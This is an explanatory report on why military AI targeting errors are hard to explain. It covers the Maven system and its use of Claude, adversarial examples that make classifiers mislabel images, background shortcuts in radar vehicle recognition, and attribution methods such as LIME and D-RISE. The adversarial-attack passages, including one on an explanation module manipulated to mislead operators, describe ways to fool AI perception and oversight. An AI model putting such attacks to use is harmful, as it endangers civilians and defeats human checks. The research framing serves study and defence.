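# Explainability tools for military AI and the limits of explaining machine errors on the battlefield

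## What are military AI systems, and what does it mean to explain one of their errors?

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use to find and identify objects, sort intelligence, recommend targets and, in some weapons, guide the attack. Their most serious error is misidentification, in which the system assigns an object, place or person to the wrong class, such as labeling a bus a missile launcher or a school a military site. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. How hard this is depends a good deal on the system, and the term "military AI" covers systems that have little in common.

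Some systems described as military AI contain no AI at all. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that armed forces have for decades used autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and that most of these follow fixed rules. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio emissions typical of radar stations and jammers. A close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles, selects targets mainly by their speed and heading. If such a gun fires on a friendly aircraft, the rule may have been too crude, but it is known, so an engineer can compare it with the recorded track and see which condition the aircraft met.

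Engineers build a machine-learned recognition program by collecting pictures that people have labelled and letting an optimisation procedure adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They do not write down what a tank looks like, so there is no such rule to consult. Armed forces run such programs on satellite images, on drone video and aboard drones themselves. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, mentions quadcopters in Ukraine that lock on to targets this way.

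A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. It usually combines machine-learned recognition with databases, maps and messaging. Sullivan's example is Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israeli officials credited with raising the number of sites they could target in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day.

### The Maven Smart System

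The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery. The data company Palantir builds the software. According to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

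Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources for its Maven system in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the number has risen since. The sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* also lists infrared observations, the locations of mobile phones and social media posts. Pentagon officials put the volume of text alone at about six million pages a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

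Users see a map that brings all of this together. A yellow box appears around each possible target that a computer-vision model has found in a satellite or drone feed. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected object, compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an army corps developed Maven through exercises, describes a step before the strike in which the software passes the request up the chain of command for approval. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

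Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and writes summaries. When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, that model was Anthropic's Claude. A former technology chief of the programme, cited by CSIS, said it helped analysts interpret an adversary's intent and found patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Officials also used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

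Reports disagree on whether the model also ranked targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Washington Post similarly reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and put them in order of priority, as summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Palantir maintains that humans select and approve every target (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026).

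These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Klare and the Post describe Maven with Claude inside it, while the Times describes Claude alone, and a point of interest becomes a target once an officer nominates it. Palantir's technical documentation, some of which CSIS reviewed, is unpublished, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. The answer affects what an explanation would have to cover: someone must account for the ranking if the model ranked a site too high, but if it only flagged the site, the larger question is why an officer nominated it.

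On 5 October 2026 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after a dispute over the company's refusal to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A week later, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that the change had made no operational difference. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, the replacements he named come from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Anyone who now wants to explain a recommendation from the first weeks of the war therefore has to explain the output of a model that Maven no longer runs.

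An error in such a system can start in many places, because several kinds of model produce the information on one screen. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike, with notes on the real technology. In it, convolutional neural networks process images, language models translate, and other statistical methods score people's contacts and movements. The image network is the simplest example of why the reason for an output is so hard to find.

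### How a neural network turns an image into a score

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel if the picture is in black and white. The first layer of the network takes a small patch of the grid, multiplies each value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. It repeats this with the same weights on each of the remaining patches. This produces a new grid with large values wherever the image contains the pattern those weights detect, perhaps a bright edge running left to right. The layer does this with many sets of weights. The next layer does the same to the resulting grids, and so on until the last layer, which computes one total for each class the network can report.

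A formula called softmax then turns the totals into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the totals are z₁, z₂ and so on, the score for class k is

score(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a drone photographs a bus, and the network's totals are 4 for "missile launcher", 2 for "fuel lorry" and 1 for "bus". These totals become scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the operators' software draws a box around anything that scores above 0.8 as a launcher, it will draw one around the bus. The 0.84 measures "missile launcher" relative to the other classes, for this image and these weights, so it does not mean that 84 out of 100 such boxes contain a launcher.

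Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. For each labelled picture, the training program computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class. The penalty is about 0.17 if the picture shows a launcher and the network gave "launcher" 0.84, but about 3.2 if the picture shows a bus and the network gave "bus" only 0.04. The program works out whether a tiny increase or decrease in each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes and moves on to more pictures. The *Project Maven* article puts the project's training set at four million or more images, labelled by people.

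The code contains instructions to multiply, add and discard negative numbers, and the same code would classify dog breeds if someone loaded different weights. No line of it explains why the system classified the bus as a launcher. No single weight represents "has a launch tube" either. An engineer could print every weight and intermediate sum for the photograph of the bus, which would be a complete and correct record of how the system produced the 0.84, but a human reader would learn almost nothing from it.

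### Three sources of opacity

Sullivan, drawing on work in computer science, separates three reasons why people may be unable to understand how a system works: somebody keeps its workings secret, the person looking lacks technical knowledge, or the model processes information in a way that doesn't match human concepts. Sullivan expects all three to apply to military systems. Armed forces will classify how their targeting software works, rightly in Sullivan's view. If they didn't, few members of the public could follow the details, and the model's processing would baffle even an expert with full access.

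A security clearance removes the first of these, and a course in machine learning removes the second. The mismatch has no such remedy, which is why Sullivan thinks it is the greatest challenge. Part of the argument is that a network may have millions or billions of weights, which makes the path from data to output "functionally impossible" to trace. This is slightly imprecise, because a computer can trace the path, since it carries out every step. People lack a translation of those steps into terms such as "wheels", "shadow" or "parked beside a barracks". Sullivan also quotes a scholar who holds that no amount of mathematical or computing knowledge would make such models intelligible. Much explainability research is based on the more hopeful assumption that a partial translation is possible.

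Opacity does more harm in some jobs than in others. Wood gives the example of AI pilots, developed under a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that outperformed human pilots in several respects in simulated dogfights. Their choices are almost certainly opaque, but close combat between fighter jets carries far less risk of mistaking the target, so Wood sees little need to explain each turn. That risk is higher for a program that picks out vehicles on a road used by both soldiers and civilians.

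### Explaining, predicting and measuring reliability

People who ask for an explanation sometimes want a prediction of the system's behaviour or a measure of its reliability instead. Explaining an output means saying why the system scored a particular photograph of a bus as a launcher. Predicting behaviour means knowing what the system will do with the next photograph, or with a hundred taken in fog. To measure reliability, testers run the system on many images for which they know what was really there (the ground truth) and count how often it is right.

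Any of these can exist without the others. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced vision models for Maven, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it aims to match or exceed human accuracy in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. A test can establish that accuracy without anyone knowing how the models work. A user who knows that a model is right 95 times in 100 still doesn't know which five images it will get wrong, or why. People can also predict errors without being able to explain them. During the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. They learned when to trust it less and took the problem to the developers, whose job was to find out what had gone wrong inside the algorithm.

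Wood argues that soldiers using a weapon in the field mainly need to know when it will work and when it will not. They can learn this by training with it, much as soldiers learn to work with animals whose minds they cannot read. Knowing why it works or fails mainly helps designers and the engineers who troubleshoot faults. The argument is strong for guns and missiles that follow a few stable rules. It is weaker for systems that learn to recognize objects, as Wood partly concedes, because training can never include every object from every angle in all weather. The system will sometimes meet a case that nobody has seen it handle, and its users may then fail to predict a misidentification.

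### Who wants the explanation, and when

An explanation can only help during an operation if somebody is there to use it. Wood sorts systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person controls at least part of the process, for instance by approving each target. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself but a person can override it. With the human off the loop, nobody supervises the machine while it acts, so an explanation can help only those who test the weapon beforehand or examine it afterwards. Palantir says Maven keeps a human in the loop. If so, a person must act before a strike goes ahead, however much or little they know about the yellow box on the screen.

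The people who ask also want different things. Take the bus again, and suppose that a strike has destroyed it.

The developer wants to know what in the training data or the weights leads the system to mistake buses for launchers, and whether a change will fix the fault without causing another. The pattern across many buses matters more to the developer than any single one. The operator, the person using the output during the operation, had far less time and needed to know only whether this box was right. Learning that the training set held too few buses photographed from above at dusk would be useful to the developer, but it would have helped the operator only as a warning before the strike.

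A commander has to decide whether the evidence justifies an attack, and so needs to know whether the recommendation rested on the image alone or also on an intercepted call and a database entry, and how old each of them was. Sullivan argues that the laws of war call for a judgement that commanders cannot properly make without this information. An investigator later asks about the whole chain, including the people in it. After the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, for example, The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models were to blame and why nobody had double-checked outdated data.

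Survivors and the families of the dead ask why the attackers mistook the bus for a target, who is responsible and whether it could happen again. They usually have no security clearance, no access to the system and no reason to care which pixels raised the score. In arguing that explanations are mainly for engineers, Wood considers the needs of designers, troubleshooters and users, but not those of survivors and families.

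## Why is a machine's failure harder to explain than its success?

Few people ask why a recognition program labelled a tank "tank". The picture showed tracks, a turret and a gun, and anyone looking at it would have given the same answer. Observers assume that the program's output depended on the same reasons they would have had, but this explanation includes nothing about what happened inside the program.

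That explanation fails when the program labels a bus "missile launcher". Nothing about the bus makes the label true, and observers who see a bus can't offer their own reasons for it. The cause has to lie somewhere between the vehicle and the screen, and many different causes would put the same yellow box on the operator's map. Glare may have hidden the windows from the sensor. A database may have listed the car park as a launch site. The training pictures may have included too few buses seen from above, or the finished model may respond too strongly to long flat roofs for some other reason. Somebody may have disguised the bus or tampered with the image. The unit may have used a program built for open desert in a city, or lowered the score the software needs to draw a box.

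A correct output usually means that the sensor, data, training, model and use were all in order and that nobody interfered, while a wrong output means only that at least one of these six conditions failed. If each condition can either hold or fail, there are 63 possible combinations of failures, and an investigator who knows only that the output was wrong can't tell which one occurred.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The journalist Kelsey Atherton writes in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that a British inquiry blamed a combination of the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation, missing communications equipment and a friend-or-foe signal that the battery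 did not receive. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules, so investigators could in principle read them. Armed forces have always had to live with error, but Atherton expects AI to add difficulty because of the kinds of errors it makes and the limits on explaining them.

Some machine errors are easy to explain. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, separates failures of information from failures of the system. An outdated database entry, such as the one that a preliminary investigation blamed for the strike on the school in Minab, would also have misled a person who consulted it. In Santoro's contrasting case, a system registers combatants using one civilian vehicle and then classifies all similar vehicles as targets. The observation is accurate, but no human analyst would draw that conclusion from it. The argument that failure is harder to explain than success therefore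 applies mainly to errors that a person would not have made.

Researchers have tried to measure how common those are. They show people and models the same pictures and compare which ones each gets wrong, using a score called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the person and the model both succeed or both fail, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both succeed or both fail on about 68. If the actual number is 78, κ is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31. The maximum κ is 1. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark study of image models, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45.

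*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people's errors on distorted pictures of everyday objects with the errors of both models and other people. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with those of any model. But under moderate distortion, when a person and a model both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong label as the person nearly as often as a second person did. Aerial and radar images might give different results, because most people have little practice with them.

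### The school bus labelled "ostrich"

The best-known example of an error that no person would make comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. If x is the picture as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, r is the change, and f gives the network's label, the task is to

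make ‖r‖ as small as possible, subject to f(x + r) = "ostrich"

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The typical change per pixel was about 0.0065, less than one per cent of the range from black to white, and people could hardly see it. The network labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich". Such pictures are known as adversarial examples.

In one test, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, but a neural network still identified about half correctly. When they instead made much smaller changes computed for that network, it got none right, so poor image quality doesn't explain these errors. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different images.

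Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, apply the result to weapons. The laws of war protect school buses in normal use, so a weapon that misclassifies one could cause a catastrophe. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that human control can serve as a fail-safe, because a human operator would never mistake the altered picture for an ostrich. But to avoid trusting the machine blindly, the operator needs to know what data it is processing and why it recommends an action, and neither is easy to get from a deep neural network. Explanations can also be attacked. In one experiment they cite, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The system still labelled it correctly, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a high standard of human control as a precaution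 against weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

The fail-safe works best on the errors that are easiest to catch anyway. An operator who sees a bus labelled "ostrich" on a road in a war zone knows that something is wrong. If the label is "missile launcher", an operator looking at a blurred shape in an image taken from several kilometres up may well agree with it. The argument also holds only if the operator looks at the picture and not just at the label.

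We know that deception caused the ostrich error, because the researchers computed the change, added it and could take it away again. That doesn't explain why a network that recognises ordinary photographs so well has this weakness, and researchers still disagree about the reason.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers first blamed overfitting, in which a network learns accidental quirks of its training pictures, or the complicated, nonlinear shape of what networks compute. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are too linear, meaning that they behave too much like simple weighted sums. For example, suppose a picture has 50,000 pixels and the weights linking them to "missile launcher" have an average size of 0.01. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.005, up where its weight is positive and down where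 it is negative. This adds 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 2.5 to the score for "missile launcher". If that score was 1 and the score for "bus" was 3, "missile launcher" now leads with 3.5. Random noise of the same strength does little because its effects mostly cancel out.

This explains how tiny changes can add up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked what the changes consist of. In their terms a feature is any number that one can compute from a picture, such as how furry the object looks. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to match the class:

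average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if that remains true after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A feature can be useful but not robust, meaning that it predicts the class well in ordinary pictures but an invisible change can reverse it. People don't perceive such features, but a training program that rewards only accuracy treats them the same as ears or tails.

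To test whether networks use image patterns that people don't notice, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this with a whole training set, which looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs in ten classes. It got 63.3% right when the researchers had picked the false labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given each class its own fixed false label. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is more striking because the visible shapes in that training set were always paired with a wrong label, so a network that relied on shapes alone would have failed almost every time.

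The invisible changes therefore contained real information about cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation limited to wheels and windows leaves out part of what the network computed, including patterns that people have no words for.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether outputs based on such patterns are errors in the usual sense. The machine may be detecting something real that people cannot perceive, or the patterns may be artefacts, like the flare that a camera lens adds to a photograph, which can help prediction without belonging to the scene. Buckner calls for a theory to tell the two apart. The gap between people and machines may be smaller than the ostrich example suggests. In experiments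 that Buckner describes, people saw nonsense images that networks had classified with high confidence, and they guessed the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

Other adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained additional copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared how the copies responded to a picture before and after the attack. If the copies' outputs also shifted, the attack had altered a pattern in the data that all of them had learned. If the outputs barely changed, the attack relied on a weakness specific to one network's weights. Random flips, small rotations and crops restored the correct label for about 86% of the pictures designed to fool only one network, but for fewer than 5% of those from an ordinary attack. Two pictures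 of buses with the same wrong label could therefore need different explanations, one about the training data and one about a single trained model. The test requires the unaltered picture for comparison, which an investigator of a battlefield error may never have.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that attacks work because networks represent more features than they have units. The features therefore overlap, and an attacker who slightly activates many of them can produce a large false signal in another. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made attacks more effective. In a realistic image network, they could not vary the overlap directly and had only indirect evidence that training against attacks reduced it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)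 concludes that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation has won general acceptance.

### Errors that follow from the training data

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that we should expect statistical learning to produce errors that look senseless to people. Training produces a function that approximates p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input x, as far as the training examples reveal it. The approximation is usually good where examples are plentiful, but the function still returns an answer where they are scarce, with no built-in signal that the input is far from anything in its training data.

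In one example, someone told a language model about a surgeon who could not operate on a boy because he was the surgeon's own child. The prompt said that the surgeon was the boy's father and asked how the two were related. The model still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A similar riddle, in which the surgeon is the mother, is common on the web, so "mother" was the likely continuation.

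They also describe a hypothetical targeting system that ranks a site highly because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts. Civilians have started to use the site for logistics since the developers collected their data. The system has matched the pattern correctly, but its recommendation is wrong. An operator who understands this mechanism has a reason to ask what may have changed at the site.

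The account helps us anticipate what kinds of error to expect, but it explains some individual errors better than others. It works for the surgeon because many readers know the riddle and can guess what the training data contained. Nobody has a comparable explanation ready for the bus and the launcher, and finding one might require searching millions of training pictures. "The label was likely, given the data" would apply equally well to any wrong label until somebody identifies which data made it likely.

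### Explaining an error rate and explaining one error

The difference is clearest in numbers. Imagine a detector that scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
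| All vehicles | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of 109.4 flags, or about 9%, are right. Launchers are so rare that even a small error rate among the other vehicles produces far more wrong flags than right ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be right.

Patriot batteries faced this kind of imbalance in 2003. Atherton cites an official review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. A system that mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have produced about 41 false alarms.

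Errors also add up when a system makes many judgements about one object. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection program that judges 95% of image patches correctly and checks items made up of 30 patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

These calculations fully explain why there are many false alarms, and a commander should know them before relying on a flag. But they don't explain why the detector flagged one particular fuel truck, because they apply equally to the roughly 100 vehicles it wrongly flagged and the 9,890 it correctly passed over. To explain the flag on this truck, somebody must find out what set it apart from the others. It may have carried a long pipe on its roof, or stood in the kind of clearing where launchers stood in the training pictures.

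An error rate also doesn't describe what the errors are like. One detector with a 1% error rate might misidentify cranes and fuel trucks, while another might misidentify school buses. *Trustworthy AI*, an article on the ethics of medical AI, argues that people can usually ignore this point with human experts, because they make similar mistakes themselves and roughly know what to expect. They lack that shared background with a machine. The article defines a "strange error" as one that results from a change in the input that people don't notice or think irrelevant, and that seems wildly wrong to them once they know the truth. Such errors can occur without an attacker. Researchers have collected ordinary photographs from the web that cause networks to make them. A low error rate is still worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are mild.

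### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

However, "it was a tank" explains a correct label only if the output depended on the tank, and a good test result doesn't establish that.

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of images showing ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, and it classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, the background alone was enough for 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

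These two results show that the background is enough to identify the vehicle. A network given the whole image may not use the background, since one trained on the vehicle alone reached 98.5% on MSTAR, but other evidence suggests that it does. Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which researchers removed the background from the images they gave to an already trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Shaya also trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% with whole images and 30.8% when training and test images showed only the vehicle, so the background lowered accuracy in new places. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), another analysis of MSTAR, points out that tests on the collection don't normally reveal the problem, because the test images have the same kind of background as the training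 images.

So an observer who explains a correct "T-72" label by pointing at the tank may be wrong about the cause. The network may have responded partly to the field around the tank in the radar image. The objection is sound with respect to the inside of the network, where the same calculations produce correct and incorrect labels, and the output includes no reasons for either. Successes seem easier to explain largely because people have a ready explanation for them and stop looking.

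Errors are still somewhat harder to explain than successes. The obvious explanation for a success is often at least partly true, as the 98.5% for the vehicle alone suggests, while there is no equally good first guess for a misidentification. Explaining an error also requires identifying what would have had to be different for the output to be right, which nobody needs to know when the output is correct. In practice, though, the objection is a reason to examine successes before deployment. Shaya recommends reporting background-only and vehicle-only results next to every accuracy figure. Testers who do this can find the fault while the labels are still correct.

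### How well people explain their own mistakes

Another objection is that if soldiers can't say why they made a mistake either, it is unfair to demand more of machines. Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve officer in the US Army's legal corps, makes a similar argument in *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), drawing on psychology experiments. In one, people memorised word pairs, and those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. None of them mentioned the words as a reason; some said they liked the box. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking why. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the woman they had rejected.

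Kovite finds the same weakness in war. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, having mistaken them for men building a fighting position, one with a weapon on his back. Enemies had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this made them see danger. The soldiers could not observe that influence on their own judgement, so they could not correct for it. Kovite expects that AI able to explain its decisions could be more transparent than people, and therefore easier to correct.

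The psychological evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then describe how they had decided. They compared these descriptions with the decision process that best fitted each person's choices. Accuracy varied a good deal, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* notes that people in the original swapped-photograph study reported only 13% of the swaps, but presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people may detect some swaps without reporting them. Kovite also accepts that people can identify an influence when it was noticeable and they find it plausible. None of these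 experiments tested soldiers under fire, whose self-knowledge may well be worse.

Investigators of human error can also draw on more than the soldier's own account. Anyone can imagine how a week of attacks might lead a soldier to mistake a sickle for a rifle. That explanation may be wrong, but it gives investigators a short list of causes to check, such as fatigue, fear or a misheard description. Fear and fatigue can't explain why a network labels a bus "missile launcher". The radar results, in which an object's surroundings influenced how networks classified it, also call for some caution about Kovite's hope that a well-designed algorithm would avoid the soldiers' bias.

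Kovite's case is stronger if it rests on experiments rather than self-explanation. Nobody can return a soldier to the same moment with the same memories and change only the sickle. But if the model and the image still exist, an engineer can cover the roof of the bus in the picture or replace the car park with a field, run the network again, and see whether the score for "missile launcher" falls.

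## Which parts of the input produced a wrong identification?

Covering the roof of the bus and running the network again is a simple attribution method. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to one output. The parts can be pixels, larger patches of an image, words in a report, whole sensors or database entries.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses an invented scenario to show how this might help. Software analysing a submarine's periscope view can't determine whether a boat is military or civilian. An officer opens a heat map for each label, in which colour marks the parts of the image that raised that label's score. The map for "military" highlights a harpoon, which the officer can discount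 after recognising that it belongs to a fishing boat. This takes the officer's own knowledge, because the map shows only which part of the image raised the score.

### Covering parts of the image

To make an occlusion map, a program slides a blank square across the picture, runs the network at each position and records how far the score falls. The importance of a pixel is the average fall over all the squares that covered it:

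importance(pixel) = average of [score(original picture) − score(covered picture)]

Suppose the network gave the bus a score of 0.84 for "missile launcher". Covering the roof lowers the score to 0.30, and covering a piece of the car park lowers it to 0.80. Each region is rated by how far the score dropped, 0.54 for the roof and 0.04 for the car park, and the user sees the photograph with a red patch over the roof. A developer could then check whether the training set includes enough buses with long, flat roofs.

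The result depends on what fills the square covering part of the image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested attribution methods on overhead images. In one example, a network gave a scene a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When they covered part of the fields with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99, and with most of the image black it was still 0.38. Networks behave unpredictably on images unlike those in their training data, and few satellite images contain black rectangles. The fields were also so large that much of them remained visible. Size is less of a problem for a bus, which one square can hide, than for an airfield. In thermal images, a reading of zero has no physical meaning, so it can't stand for "nothing there".

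LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. The network scores every copy. The program then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

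Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and so on. The program chooses the weights w so that g(z) matches the network's scores as closely as possible, and it counts errors more heavily for copies that resemble the original. The user sees the few patches with the largest positive weights, on a grey background.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly. It learned to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow, so it labelled almost anything on snow "wolf". They showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 people with some training in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the image patches that LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Similarly, if a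 classifier labelled a bus "missile launcher" and the highlighted patches lay mostly on the gravel around the bus, a developer would have reason to suspect that the classifier was relying on the background.

LIME also works on text, which matters for decision-support systems that process written reports. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that labelled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on its test set. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A model that reads intelligence reports might similarly respond to the standard heading of one unit's reports, and a developer could use LIME to find this.

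LIME can trace a wrong identification only to something that a patch of the image can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any brownish photograph "retro". No single patch makes a photograph brownish, so greying out patches doesn't explain the label. Dusk and haze also affect a whole drone image, and a developer who suspects them would do better to change the brightness or contrast of the entire picture and run the network again.

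### Explaining a box on the screen

The model behind a display like Maven's is an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as classify them. It returns many candidate boxes, each with a position, a score for containing any object and a score for each class. Covering part of the image may shift a box or split it in two, so a program can't measure the effect simply by comparing one score before and after.

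Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with a method named D-RISE. It builds on Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who had used random masks to explain image classifiers. The program makes about 5,000 masks by dividing the picture into a 16 × 16 grid, hiding each cell with a probability of one half, and blurring and shifting the result. It runs the detector on every masked picture and looks for the box most similar to the one that needs explaining:

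similarity = overlap of the boxes × agreement of the class scores × object score

The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. The similarity is the product of the overlap, the agreement and the object score, so a low value for any of the three makes it low. For example, an overlap of 0.8, an agreement of 0.9 and an object score of 0.7 give a similarity of about 0.50. Finally, the program adds up all the masks, each weighted by its similarity. Areas that were visible whenever the detector still produced the box appear bright.

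The bright areas in D-RISE's maps often lay outside the detector's box. One detector used ski poles to find skis and a tap to find a sink. A map of the bus might likewise show that the detector was responding to a radar mast beside it. D-RISE can also help explain a missed object. The user draws a box where the detector should have found a launcher, and D-RISE shows which parts of the picture support that detection. The method needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, says of the original RISE. A government tester could therefore use it on a contractor's model without seeing the weights. Because it runs the detector thousands of times per picture, it is better suited to a developer's office than to a live drone feed.

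### Following the gradient

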